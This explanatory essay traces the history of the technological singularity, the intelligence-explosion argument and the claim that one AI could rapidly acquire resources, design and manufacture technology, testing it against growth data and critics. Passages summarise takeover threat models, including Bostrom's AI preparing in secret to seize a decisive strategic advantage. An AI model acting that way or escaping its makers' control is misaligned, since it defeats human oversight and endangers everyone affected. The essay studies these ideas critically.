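# The technological singularity and the claim that an AI could rapidly take over resource acquisition, manufacturing and design

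## Where the idea of a singularity came from

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict or control. In most accounts, the cause is artificial intelligence (AI). Once machines are better than people at intellectual work, including designing machines, they could build better successors, which could build better ones in turn. Some writers name other causes, such as brain–computer interfaces and biological enhancement. Writers also disagree about whether the singularity is a date, a process or only a limit to forecasting.

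Some writers add a stronger claim, that a single AI could upgrade itself, acquire resources, design new technology and manufacture it, within a short period and without human help. Mathematicians discussed runaway machine intelligence from the 1950s, but the idea of one machine that also controls its own resources and manufacturing took its strong form around 2001.

### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

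In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving in the ordinary way, for example by growing without limit. The earliest known use of the word for technology is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of the Hungarian-American mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how technology was advancing ever faster and changing the way people live. The trend seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave the conversation one sentence, did not mention intelligent machines, and left it unclear which of the two men chose the word. He also admitted in a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the first draft in haste (Ulam, 1957), so not much should be inferred from the phrase. However, "essential singularity"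 has an exact mathematical meaning, which both men knew. In any region around such a point, however small, the function takes values arbitrarily close to every complex number, so knowing that an input is near the point gives almost no information about the function's value. If Ulam meant the term technically, he was describing unpredictability more than speed.

Von Neumann came closer to the modern idea in his work on machines that build machines, which he began in the late 1940s. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote his idea of a critical size of "complication". A machine below that size can only make machines simpler than itself, but each machine above it can make others more complex and more capable than itself, and the process can become "explosive". Von Neumann never managed to define complication precisely. He also assumed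 a practically unlimited supply of parts floating in a large container, so he did not address where the materials would come from.

Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, reached a similar conclusion in 1951. He expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage to take control, and Muehlhauser (2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that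 it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. This passage is the best known in the paper, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted it at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Good also guessed that the machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry, which has proved a good guess, and claimed that human survival depended on building it early.

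Vinge applied the word "singularity", which Good had not used, to superhuman intelligence. He did so first on a scientific panel in 1982 and then in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. In *Omni* he compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was concerned partly as a novelist, since an intelligible story set more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between to hold progress back. In 2001, Vinge said that von Neumann's notion had not been quite the same as his own. Both expected a future that nobody could know in advance, but Vinge thought the fundamental reason was that technology would create something smarter than humans.

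Vinge's 1993 essay for a NASA symposium turned this into an argument. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected fast change afterwards by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests each variation by letting animals live or die, while people can run the test in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations at much higher speed would exceed people by a comparable margin. He also distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind running faster, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality, and remarked that a dog's mind run at high speed might never reach a human insight, even after a thousand years' worth of thinking.

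Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. If the brain's hardware was far more powerful than most people thought, or if machine thought was impossible in principle, computer performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the growing complexity of chip design. This would be a golden age of powerful hardware, but also an end of progress. Computing power has kept growing, so the sign of failure he described has not appeared, but that does not show that the rest of his argument is right. He returned to the question in a talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates to 2007.

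### The dates, and how they stand

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books popularized the term, predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that human-level AI would arrive by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He reached them by extending trends, based on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the principle that technology speeds its own development. An entry on the discussion site LessWrong lists Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans among the trends that people cite for this view.

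Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023 without the superhuman intelligence he had in mind. His wider range, 2005 to 2030, is still open in late 2026, and Kurzweil's two dates, 2029 and 2045, are still ahead. AI systems now beat most people at many intellectual tasks, but specialists still dispute whether any system matches people across the full range of them, which is the condition Kurzweil set for 2029.

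Older forecasts fared badly. The twentieth century ended without the machine Good had predicted. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected the computing capability for human-level AI before 2010, and ten years later he moved human-level AI itself to 2040. Vinge mentioned a critic who had pointed out that enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years. A hardware trend can indicate when enough computation will be available, but not when somebody will work out how to use it. Vinge thought the software would take many false starts and so arrive only after the hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. This implies a later date than the hardware trend gives, but not how much later.

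### Three meanings, and a fourth from mathematics

By the 2000s, people were using the word "singularity" for several theses. *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007) sorts them into three schools and gives a core claim and a strong claim for each. It was written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

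The first school, associated with Kurzweil, is accelerating change. Its core claim is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong form, change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new inventions will arrive.

The second is the event horizon, Vinge's thesis, which is named after the boundary of a black hole. Its core claim is that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind. The strong version adds that nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do without being at least as clever, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. To know where Deep Blue will move, you must play at its level.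 But the example doesn't fully support the strong version, because a weak player who can't foresee Deep Blue's moves can still predict quite reliably that it will win. People may likewise know what a system is trying to achieve without knowing how it will do so.

The third school is Good's intelligence explosion, in which better minds make still better minds. Yudkowsky, who counted himself in this school, compared the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, the process grows rapidly until it reaches physical limits. If the average is below one, it dies out.

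Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecast that extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong horizon thesis, on which events after that arrival should be unpredictable. It also contradicts the strong explosion thesis, on which progress should then run much faster than the old curve.

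The theses also come apart in imaginable worlds:

- **Accelerating change alone.** Human researchers improve computers, medicines and energy supply at an ever faster pace for another century, but no machine ever surpasses them at invention. Forecasters keep extending the curves and keep being right. Vinge considered a world of this kind and denied it the name of singularity; he thought it would have a "glut of technical riches" that people never properly absorbed.
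- **A horizon alone.** A laboratory builds one machine wiser than any person and then finds that it cannot build a better one, even with the machine's advice. The pace of invention stays ordinary, but governments follow counsel that nobody could have foreseen.
- **An intelligence explosion alone.** After centuries of steady progress, an AI improves its own software a hundredfold in a year and then reaches the limit of its hardware. Its owners use it only to prove theorems, and daily life five years later looks much as forecasters had expected.

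Some writers in the technology-minded Extropian movement of the 1990s used the word "singularity" for the moment when technological development is fastest, just before it begins to slow. Yudkowsky objected that this definition identifies a moment without explaining why it matters. More recently, Zhang and colleagues have treated the singularity as an end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads to it, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps build more capable AI, whether or not people take part. Their account describes only the third school.

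In mathematics, the word can also have a literal sense, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose a quantity takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The intervals add up to twenty years, by which time the quantity has doubled infinitely often. By contrast, a quantity that grows exponentially, such as one that doubles every ten years, becomes enormous but is finite at every date. Since no stock of machines or knowledge can become infinite, a model that produces the first kind of curve must fail somewhere before the date at which the curve reaches infinity.

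Few people who speak of a technological singularity mean the term literally. In 1993 Vinge described it as a point where "our models must be discarded", and in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) presented his own term as an analogy.

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, a leading AI company, declared that the singularity was under way, but he described it as a continuing exponential with no single tipping point. That view is close to the first school's. A person can accept it without believing that the future is unknowable or that AI improvement will escape its makers' control.

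### What it would mean for an AI to upgrade itself

The picture of a machine that rewrites itself owes much to Yudkowsky's idea of "seed AI". In a mailing-list message of November 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term and defined a seed AI as one that understands and can rewrite its own source code, the instructions that programmers type. The idea is usually dated later, to 2001, when he published a long treatment of it.

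Today's leading AI systems do not fit that picture well. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer can follow, such as a method for alphabetizing names. Programmers write the algorithms by which an AI system learns, but they do not write most of what the system learns. That is stored in the AI model, a very large set of numbers together with the procedure that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer.

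Training sets the numbers in a model. A computer runs the model on vast amounts of text or practice tasks, measures how far each output falls short, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved it. After enough of these shifts, the model can translate, write programs or hold a conversation, although nobody can tell from the numbers how it does so. Training and running a model take computing power, the amount of calculation that the available chips can do. A leading model needs many thousands of specialised chips for training and more to serve its users afterwards. A better learning algorithm can reach the same ability with less computing power, so researchers can make progress by adding computing power or by improving the algorithm.

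A model by itself only produces outputs. An AI agent is a model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools. The model outputs an action to take, such as a web search or a computer command. The program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then outputs the next action. Such an agent can write and test software for hours, and with access to a bank account or a laboratory robot, it could in principle spend money or run experiments.

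"Upgrading itself" can therefore mean different things. Zhang and colleagues sort existing self-improving systems by what they change: the model's written instructions, its stored memories and skills, the numbers inside the model, or the surrounding program code. An agent can improve its instructions or memories by keeping better notes, which takes very few extra resources. Helping to train a more capable successor is much closer to what Good had in mind, but that training always requires chips and electricity.

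### The compound claim

The clearest early statement of the strong claim about resources, design and manufacture is in the Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 as a study of how to make advanced AI benevolent. In his default scenario, a single seed AI becomes superintelligent and then develops extremely advanced technology, including nanotechnology, by the fastest physically possible route. By nanotechnology he meant roughly what later chapters call molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building objects with machines that position individual molecules. The first such AI would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

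Part of this was deliberate caution. Yudkowsky compared his task to designing a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half the expected traffic will come, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much, most of it heavy lorries. Likewise, he argued, a designer of safe AI should prepare for an AI that becomes superintelligent in weeks or hours, even if a cautious forecaster would say months or years, and that has its own nanotechnology and no need to cooperate with people. The scenario was also a prediction, since he thought it the most likely outcome. He presented it as a hope as well as a warning, because a friendly AI was meant to use the same powers to see humanity safely through the transition.

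Yudkowsky presented the AI's physical power as a direct consequence of how fast it could improve itself. Faster thinking shortens any task that consists mainly of thinking, but it takes a separate argument to show that mining, machining and chemical reactions will keep pace. By 2008 he had widened the claim somewhat, to say that a sufficiently powerful intelligence might need only a short time to achieve molecular nanotechnology or some other form of rapid infrastructure.

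The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the most influential account of the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described how an AI might improve itself, prepare in secret and then use technology it had designed to act on the world. He argued that if an AI's abilities rose quickly, one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. Bostrom was more guarded than Yudkowsky and presented this sequence as one possibility.

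The compound claim is that an AI could (1) upgrade itself, (2) acquire resources, (3) design new technology and (4) manufacture it, all (5) quickly and without human help. Each part can be true while others are false. An AI might greatly improve its own software but still own nothing and run on chips that its makers can switch off. Computer worms with almost no intelligence took over other people's machines decades ago, so programs that can neither improve themselves nor design anything can still acquire some resources. An AI might design a new drug but have to wait for human chemists to make it and for patients to try it. An automated factory may make goods from designs that only people understand.

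Without the fifth part, the other four describe something quite familiar. AI companies already use AI to help build better AI, raise money, design new chips and have them manufactured, but this takes a very large number of people and years of work. The speed and the absence of those people would be new, and either could happen without the other. A country mobilising for war can build factories very fast with human workers, and a fully automated industry might grow slowly.

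Speed and self-improvement are also separate ideas. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are the differences between a singularity* notes that a sudden leap in AI does not require AI to improve itself, since improvements by human researchers might be enough. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but expects a slow takeoff, where takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it.

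The compound claim needs all its parts to be true, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. If each of the five parts had an 80 per cent chance and they were independent, the whole would have a chance of about 33 per cent. They are surely not independent. A machine clever enough to redesign itself would probably also be good at earning money and at engineering, so success in one part should raise the odds of the others. Multiplying the separate chances may therefore understate the probability of the whole. But greater intelligence helps only to the extent that a lack of it limits each part, and how far it limits a mine, a chip factory or a clinical trial is an empirical question.

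## Accelerating and hyperbolic growth in history

Accelerating change is the easiest of the three theses to test, because it concerns the past as well as the future. If technology speeds up its own development, long records of population, economic output and computing should show growth that keeps getting faster. Some of them do over thousands of years, but most don't over the past sixty years, with computing as the main exception.

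Growth can be linear, exponential or hyperbolic. Linear growth adds the same amount every year, and exponential growth adds the same percentage. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rises as the quantity gets larger, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The three quantities below all start at 100 and grow by about 1 in the first year.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
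| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 150 | 164 | 200 |
| 80 | 180 | 222 | 500 |
| 90 | 190 | 245 | 1,000 |
| 99 | 199 | 268 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 270 | infinite |

The hyperbolic quantity grows by 1 per cent a year when it is at 100, by 2 per cent at 200 and by 10 per cent at 1,000. Its first doubling takes fifty years, so its growth looks ordinary for a long time.

### The end of the world on 13 November 2026

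In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, fitted a curve of this kind to world population in the journal *Science*. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, because more animals compete for the same food. The three argued that people might be different. They can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming its environment and may therefore grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and the best fit was

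N = 179 billion ÷ T^0.99

where N is the number of people and T is the number of years left until late 2026. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the years remaining. When none remain, the population is infinite. The authors named the day as Friday 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years. The curve fitted the data to within about 7 per cent, and they calculated that Napoleon could have used it to predict the date to within 30 years. They were at least half joking. Our great-great-grandchildren would not starve, they wrote, but would be squeezed to death.

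| Year | Formula, start of year (billions) | United Nations estimate, mid-year (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

For early October 2026, five weeks before the date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people. The actual number is a little over 8 billion.

For decades the prediction seemed to hold up. Umpleby's 1987 update in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still above the predicted curve in 1994. But the growth rate had fallen below the rate the formula requires much earlier. The formula requires growth of about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. Actual growth peaked at just over 2 per cent in the late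 1960s and then fell, to about 1 per cent today. Because population had been ahead of the formula, the slower growth did not erase its lead until the mid-1990s.

*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure to the lack of any resource limit in the model. That does not explain the timing very well, since food production per person was rising while population growth slowed. A better explanation is the fall in the birth rate, from an average of about five children per woman in the early 1960s to little more than two now. Von Foerster and his colleagues had thought that getting families down to this size would take a deliberate control mechanism, which would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. Some governments did apply pressure, China's above all, but in most countries couples made the change themselves.

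Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a model that goes to infinity can still be good for part of its range. This one failed almost sixty years before the date at which it reaches infinity, which is a reason not to treat that date as a forecast.

### More people, more ideas, more people

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola an economic explanation. He assumed that for most of history population was as large as the technology of the time could feed, so a better plough led to more people rather than richer people. He also assumed that everyone is equally likely to have a new idea, and that everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, so technology improves twice as fast and population also grows twice as fast. The hyperbolic column above follows this rule, which is almost the same as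 von Foerster's.

Kremer found that the growth rate of population was roughly proportional to its size over most of the last million years. He also used a kind of natural experiment, in which rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another, when the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by the time Europeans reconnected them. The regions' technology did rank in order of size, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in much besides size, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate, but the result is hard to explain if technology advances at the same pace everywhere.

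In Kremer's feedback loop, more people produce more ideas, and more ideas support a larger population. The second effect ended once incomes had risen far enough that parents chose to have fewer children. New ideas then made people richer instead of more numerous, which Kremer's full model allows for. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while income per person grew at a steady 1.7 per cent a year.

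Total output depends on both population and income per person, so it might keep accelerating after population has stopped doing so. Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic rule to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with random shocks to represent events such as epidemics. In his preferred estimate, each doubling of the world economy raises its growth rate by almost half, and output goes to infinity at a median date of 2047. Roodman doesn't take this literally, since it would break the laws of physics. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that output may yet collapse or rise enormously, with AI the most plausible cause of a rise.

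In Roodman's model, past growth affects future growth only through the current size of the economy, which is a weakness when predicting the date. A commenter in the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* points out that fast and slow periods tend to persist, and that growth has been relatively slow for about forty years. For that reason alone, he would add at least twenty to forty years to Roodman's date. The commenter also thinks population growth may have driven the earlier acceleration, in which case the cause of the hyperbolic growth is gone.

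### Growth in steps

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described the same history as a series of periods, each with its own constant growth rate. In the version he preferred, world output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and it doubles every 6.3 years under fully developed industry. Growth in each period is more than a hundred times faster than in the one before. His curve missed the data by 1.7 per cent on average, while the best hyperbola missed by 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004.

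Hanson then estimated that after another step of similar size, the economy would double about every two weeks. In a later version of the paper, he suggested "weakly" that such a mode might appear within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. His caution is warranted because the pattern rests on two transitions between economic modes and a third borrowed from the evolution of animal brains. Nobody measured output for most of the period either, so the figures he used were estimated from population, on the assumption that income per person hardly changed.

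The preferred version has also failed its first real test. Hanson's formula put industry at its halfway point in 2020, which implies that output should have been doubling about every twelve and a half years by then. By Roodman's figures, the most recent doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. Growth has moved away from the 6.3-year doubling time it was supposed to approach.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

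Kurzweil's law, which he set out in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and a 2001 essay, covers much more than economics. He argued that in any evolutionary process, from the first cells to modern computers, each stage supplies better tools for making the next, so progress tends to speed up exponentially. Progress in a single technology slows as it nears its limits, but then a new technology takes over. His best evidence is the amount of calculation a dollar can buy, which kept rising as engineers moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

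In Kurzweil's simplest model, knowledge leads to faster computers, which in turn add to knowledge, and the result is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. A double exponential still has a finite value at every date, as Ord points out, so Kurzweil's singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

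William Nordhaus (2017) confirmed the computing trend in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, finding that the cost of a standard calculation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. But Kurzweil wanted to show that progress in general is accelerating, and for this he relied on charts of milestones such as the origin of life, the first mammals, writing and the telephone. One axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred, and the other shows the time until the next one. On logarithmic scales, the points fall roughly on a straight line, with the intervals shrinking towards zero at about the present day.

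Critics, among them the biologist P. Z. Myers, objected that the line depends on which events Kurzweil chose and how he spaced them. He can treat the appearance of a whole class of animals as one event but list the telephone and the computer separately. Part of the problem is that the gap after an event can't be longer than the time since it happened, so recent events must have short gaps. If the listed events happened 1,000 years ago, 100 years ago, 10 years ago and last year, the gaps are 900, 90 and 9 years, which fall on a straight line whatever the events were. A chronicler in 1500 who remembered recent times better than ancient ones could have drawn the same line, ending in 1500.

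Kurzweil replied in *The Singularity Is Near* by plotting fifteen lists of events compiled by other people, including lists from an encyclopedia and a museum, which showed the same trend. This is a good answer to the charge that he picked the events to suit his theory, but a much weaker answer to the geometrical point, since all fifteen compilers lived at about the same time and knew far more about the last few centuries than about the Jurassic. He also wrote that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001, but nobody can check this claim without a unit of progress, and none exists.

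Economists have a rough measure of technology called total factor productivity, which is the output that more labour and capital do not explain. It should grow faster and faster if technology in general is accelerating. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compared models of it across countries and periods and found strong evidence that it grows by roughly constant amounts, which is linear growth and slower even than exponential growth.

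### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, asked what economic statistics should look like if a singularity were approaching. He defined an economic singularity as growth that keeps rising as computers improve, and used 20 per cent a year as the threshold. His answer depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, such as labour, energy and materials. If they can do so easily, the economy shifts towards the inputs that improve fastest, and growth accelerates. Otherwise, the slow-improving inputs limit growth, and further progress in computing eventually stops mattering.

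He first looked at consumers. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slightly slows overall growth. He then applied six tests to production in the United States.

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can readily replace labour (a measure of this exceeds 1) | About 1 | Ambiguous |
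| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1 per cent a year in 2000–2014 | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100 per cent | Rising by about half a percentage point a year | Passed, but about 100 years away |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Slowly falling since 1960 | Failed |
| Information capital, such as computers and software, becomes most of the capital stock | Rising slowly | Passed, but over 100 years away |
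| Industries outside computing show unexplained gains, a sign that statisticians are missing better technology | No broad gains | Failed |

The final version came out in a journal in 2021. According to the forum discussion, it included tests of whether capital goods were getting much cheaper and whether wages were accelerating, and both tests failed. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

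The dates of a century or more are less reliable than the test results. Nordhaus got them by extending current trends at their current pace, which can't capture an acceleration that hasn't begun. In his simulation, with computers improving by 10 per cent a year, growth takes about seventy years to exceed the range of his chart. The tests are better at recognising a singularity already under way than at predicting one.

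The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now repeats the exercise every month. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators and adds nine, including interest rates and electricity generation. It drops the ratio of capital to output because that ratio could fall even during a singularity, if an economy of self-multiplying machines eventually got more output from each unit of capital. In the July 2026 update, two indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The May count in the lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) was two, three and seven. The lab sees no decisive evidence so far.

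Even the two strong results, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are weaker than they sound. Both were rising before modern AI and have continued to rise as they did then. The lab compares each indicator with its level in 2010, not with its earlier trend, so an old trend that continues can score as strong evidence. Output and productivity, where a singularity would matter most, are neutral. Another neutral indicator bears directly on the compound claim. It measures how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers anywhere along the supply chain. That share would reach 100 per cent if machines made machines without human help, but it is flat or falling slightly.

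The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimated American productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9 per cent, just under the long-run average. Even a higher figure would not settle whether AI is speeding up growth. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that output per hour also rises when firms shed surplus hours after a downturn, even without new technology.

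### From history to self-improving AI

Slow growth now is not strong evidence that growth will stay slow. An economist in 1700 with perfect statistics would have seen little reason to expect the industrial revolution. The long record shows that growth rates can change enormously, and Kremer's model gives a plausible reason why growth could reinforce itself for thousands of years. The record also shows that this feedback loop can fail while people are still producing new ideas if one part of it stops responding, as happened when birth rates stopped rising with income.

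AI might restore that link. If AI systems could do research as well as people, a company could add researchers by buying chips, without waiting for people to be born and educated. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automated production would raise growth dramatically in a wide range of models. But the curves of von Foerster, Kremer and Hanson are based on data from a world in which people did the inventing. We need measurements of AI research itself to estimate how much a better AI helps its makers find the next improvement, and how soon improvements get harder to find.

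## The intelligence-explosion argument

I. J. Good's 1965 argument starts from a definition and reasons about what a machine that met it could do, so it doesn't depend on a historical growth curve. Philosophers have since restated the argument to make its assumptions explicit, and critics have attacked nearly all of them. The most important assumption is that an AI slightly better than its makers could improve on its own abilities by as much as they had improved on theirs.

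### Good's argument in steps

Good's passage is only three sentences long and leaves some steps out. In full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
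4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it could design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to the better machine, and to each one after it.
6. Machines that can design better successors will do so.
7. Machine intelligence will therefore rise far above human intelligence.

Ord points out that Good left the repetition in step 5 implicit. Step 3 follows from the definition, but step 4 is less secure. Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, while thousands of engineers build a modern AI system, using knowledge accumulated over generations. A machine could outperform each engineer and still fall short of what they do together. The argument also leaves the size of each improvement open. A machine that improves itself a thousand times, by less and less each time, may end up only slightly better than when it began.

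### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, made the argument stricter. Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, distinguished three levels. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the cleverest person, and AI++ is at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises, each of which holds only "absent defeaters", are:

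1. People will create human-level AI before long.
2. Human-level AI will lead to AI+ soon after.
3. AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concluded that AI++ will arrive before too long, unless a defeater intervenes. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades, although he thought years a reasonable estimate for the later steps. His conclusion could therefore be true even if the whole process took a lifetime.

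A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include wars, shortages, laws against the research and a lack of interest in it. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely obstacle, since people might decide to stop, or an AI+ might see that creating a successor was not in its own interest. He limited the term because counting everything that could prevent an explosion as a defeater would make the conclusion almost empty, but he admitted that the boundary is blurred for limited resources. If a chip shortage counts as a defeater, the argument can be sound even if such a shortage prevents an explosion.

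Chalmers also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which AIs design faster processors and then run on them. If each doubling of speed takes the AIs two years of their own time, each takes half as much calendar time as the last, and in theory speed becomes infinite after four calendar years. Either explosion could happen without the other, and a very fast system of ordinary intelligence might still get a great deal done.

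### Reaching the human level and passing it

Chalmers gave two arguments for his first premise. First, the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. He judged intelligence by behaviour alone, which avoids the question of whether the machine would be conscious.

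Two of the main critics do not contest this premise. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh expected superhuman AI within thirty or forty years. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. Both doubt that runaway growth would follow.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, a way of making AI that developers can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers pointed out that doing it better does not produce geniuses. A perfect simulation of a brain would be no more intelligent than the person it copied, although it might run faster. Machine learning looks more promising, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the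 training.

Walsh asked why such improvements should come soon. He wrote that progress in learning algorithms had been neither fast nor easy, and that a system often reaches a level at a task that no amount of adjustment will improve. He attributed the successes of the time, in speech recognition and computer vision, largely to bigger networks and more data. That explanation supports Chalmers's argument more than it weakens it, because making a network bigger is also a way of extending a method, and developers have kept getting more capable systems that way in the decade since. But bigger networks need more chips, so an AI could not extend a method this way by thinking alone.

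Walsh also objected that human intelligence is just one point on a spectrum from cockroaches through mice to people, so there is no reason to expect runaway growth to begin at the human level. He is right that the threshold may lie elsewhere, and Chalmers allowed that a less intelligent system with a talent for self-improvement might start the process. But if the human level is not special, there is also no reason for progress to stop there, which is all the second premise requires.

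Human intelligence could be close to the highest possible. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached that limit. Walsh replied that the limit might not be far above us, but he agreed that electronic machines probably have more room to grow than brains do. Data centres are free of the limit that the birth canal places on skull size.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

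All three of Chalmers's premises assume that intelligence can be compared across very different systems. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, denied this in a 2017 essay on the implausibility of an intelligence explosion. He argued that a person is specialised in being a person, just as an octopus is specialised in being an octopus. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

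Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He replied that most of the possible problems the theorem covers contain no pattern, but the real world is full of patterns. An old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased estimates the chance of heads as the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about two-thirds. The rule can learn any fixed bias, but a person can also notice that the results repeat every three tosses. In a world where such patterns sometimes occur, the person's method is more general than the rule.

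This is a good answer to the theorem. It shows that one mind can be more general than another, but not that we can rank every pair of minds on one scale, since each may be better at some things.

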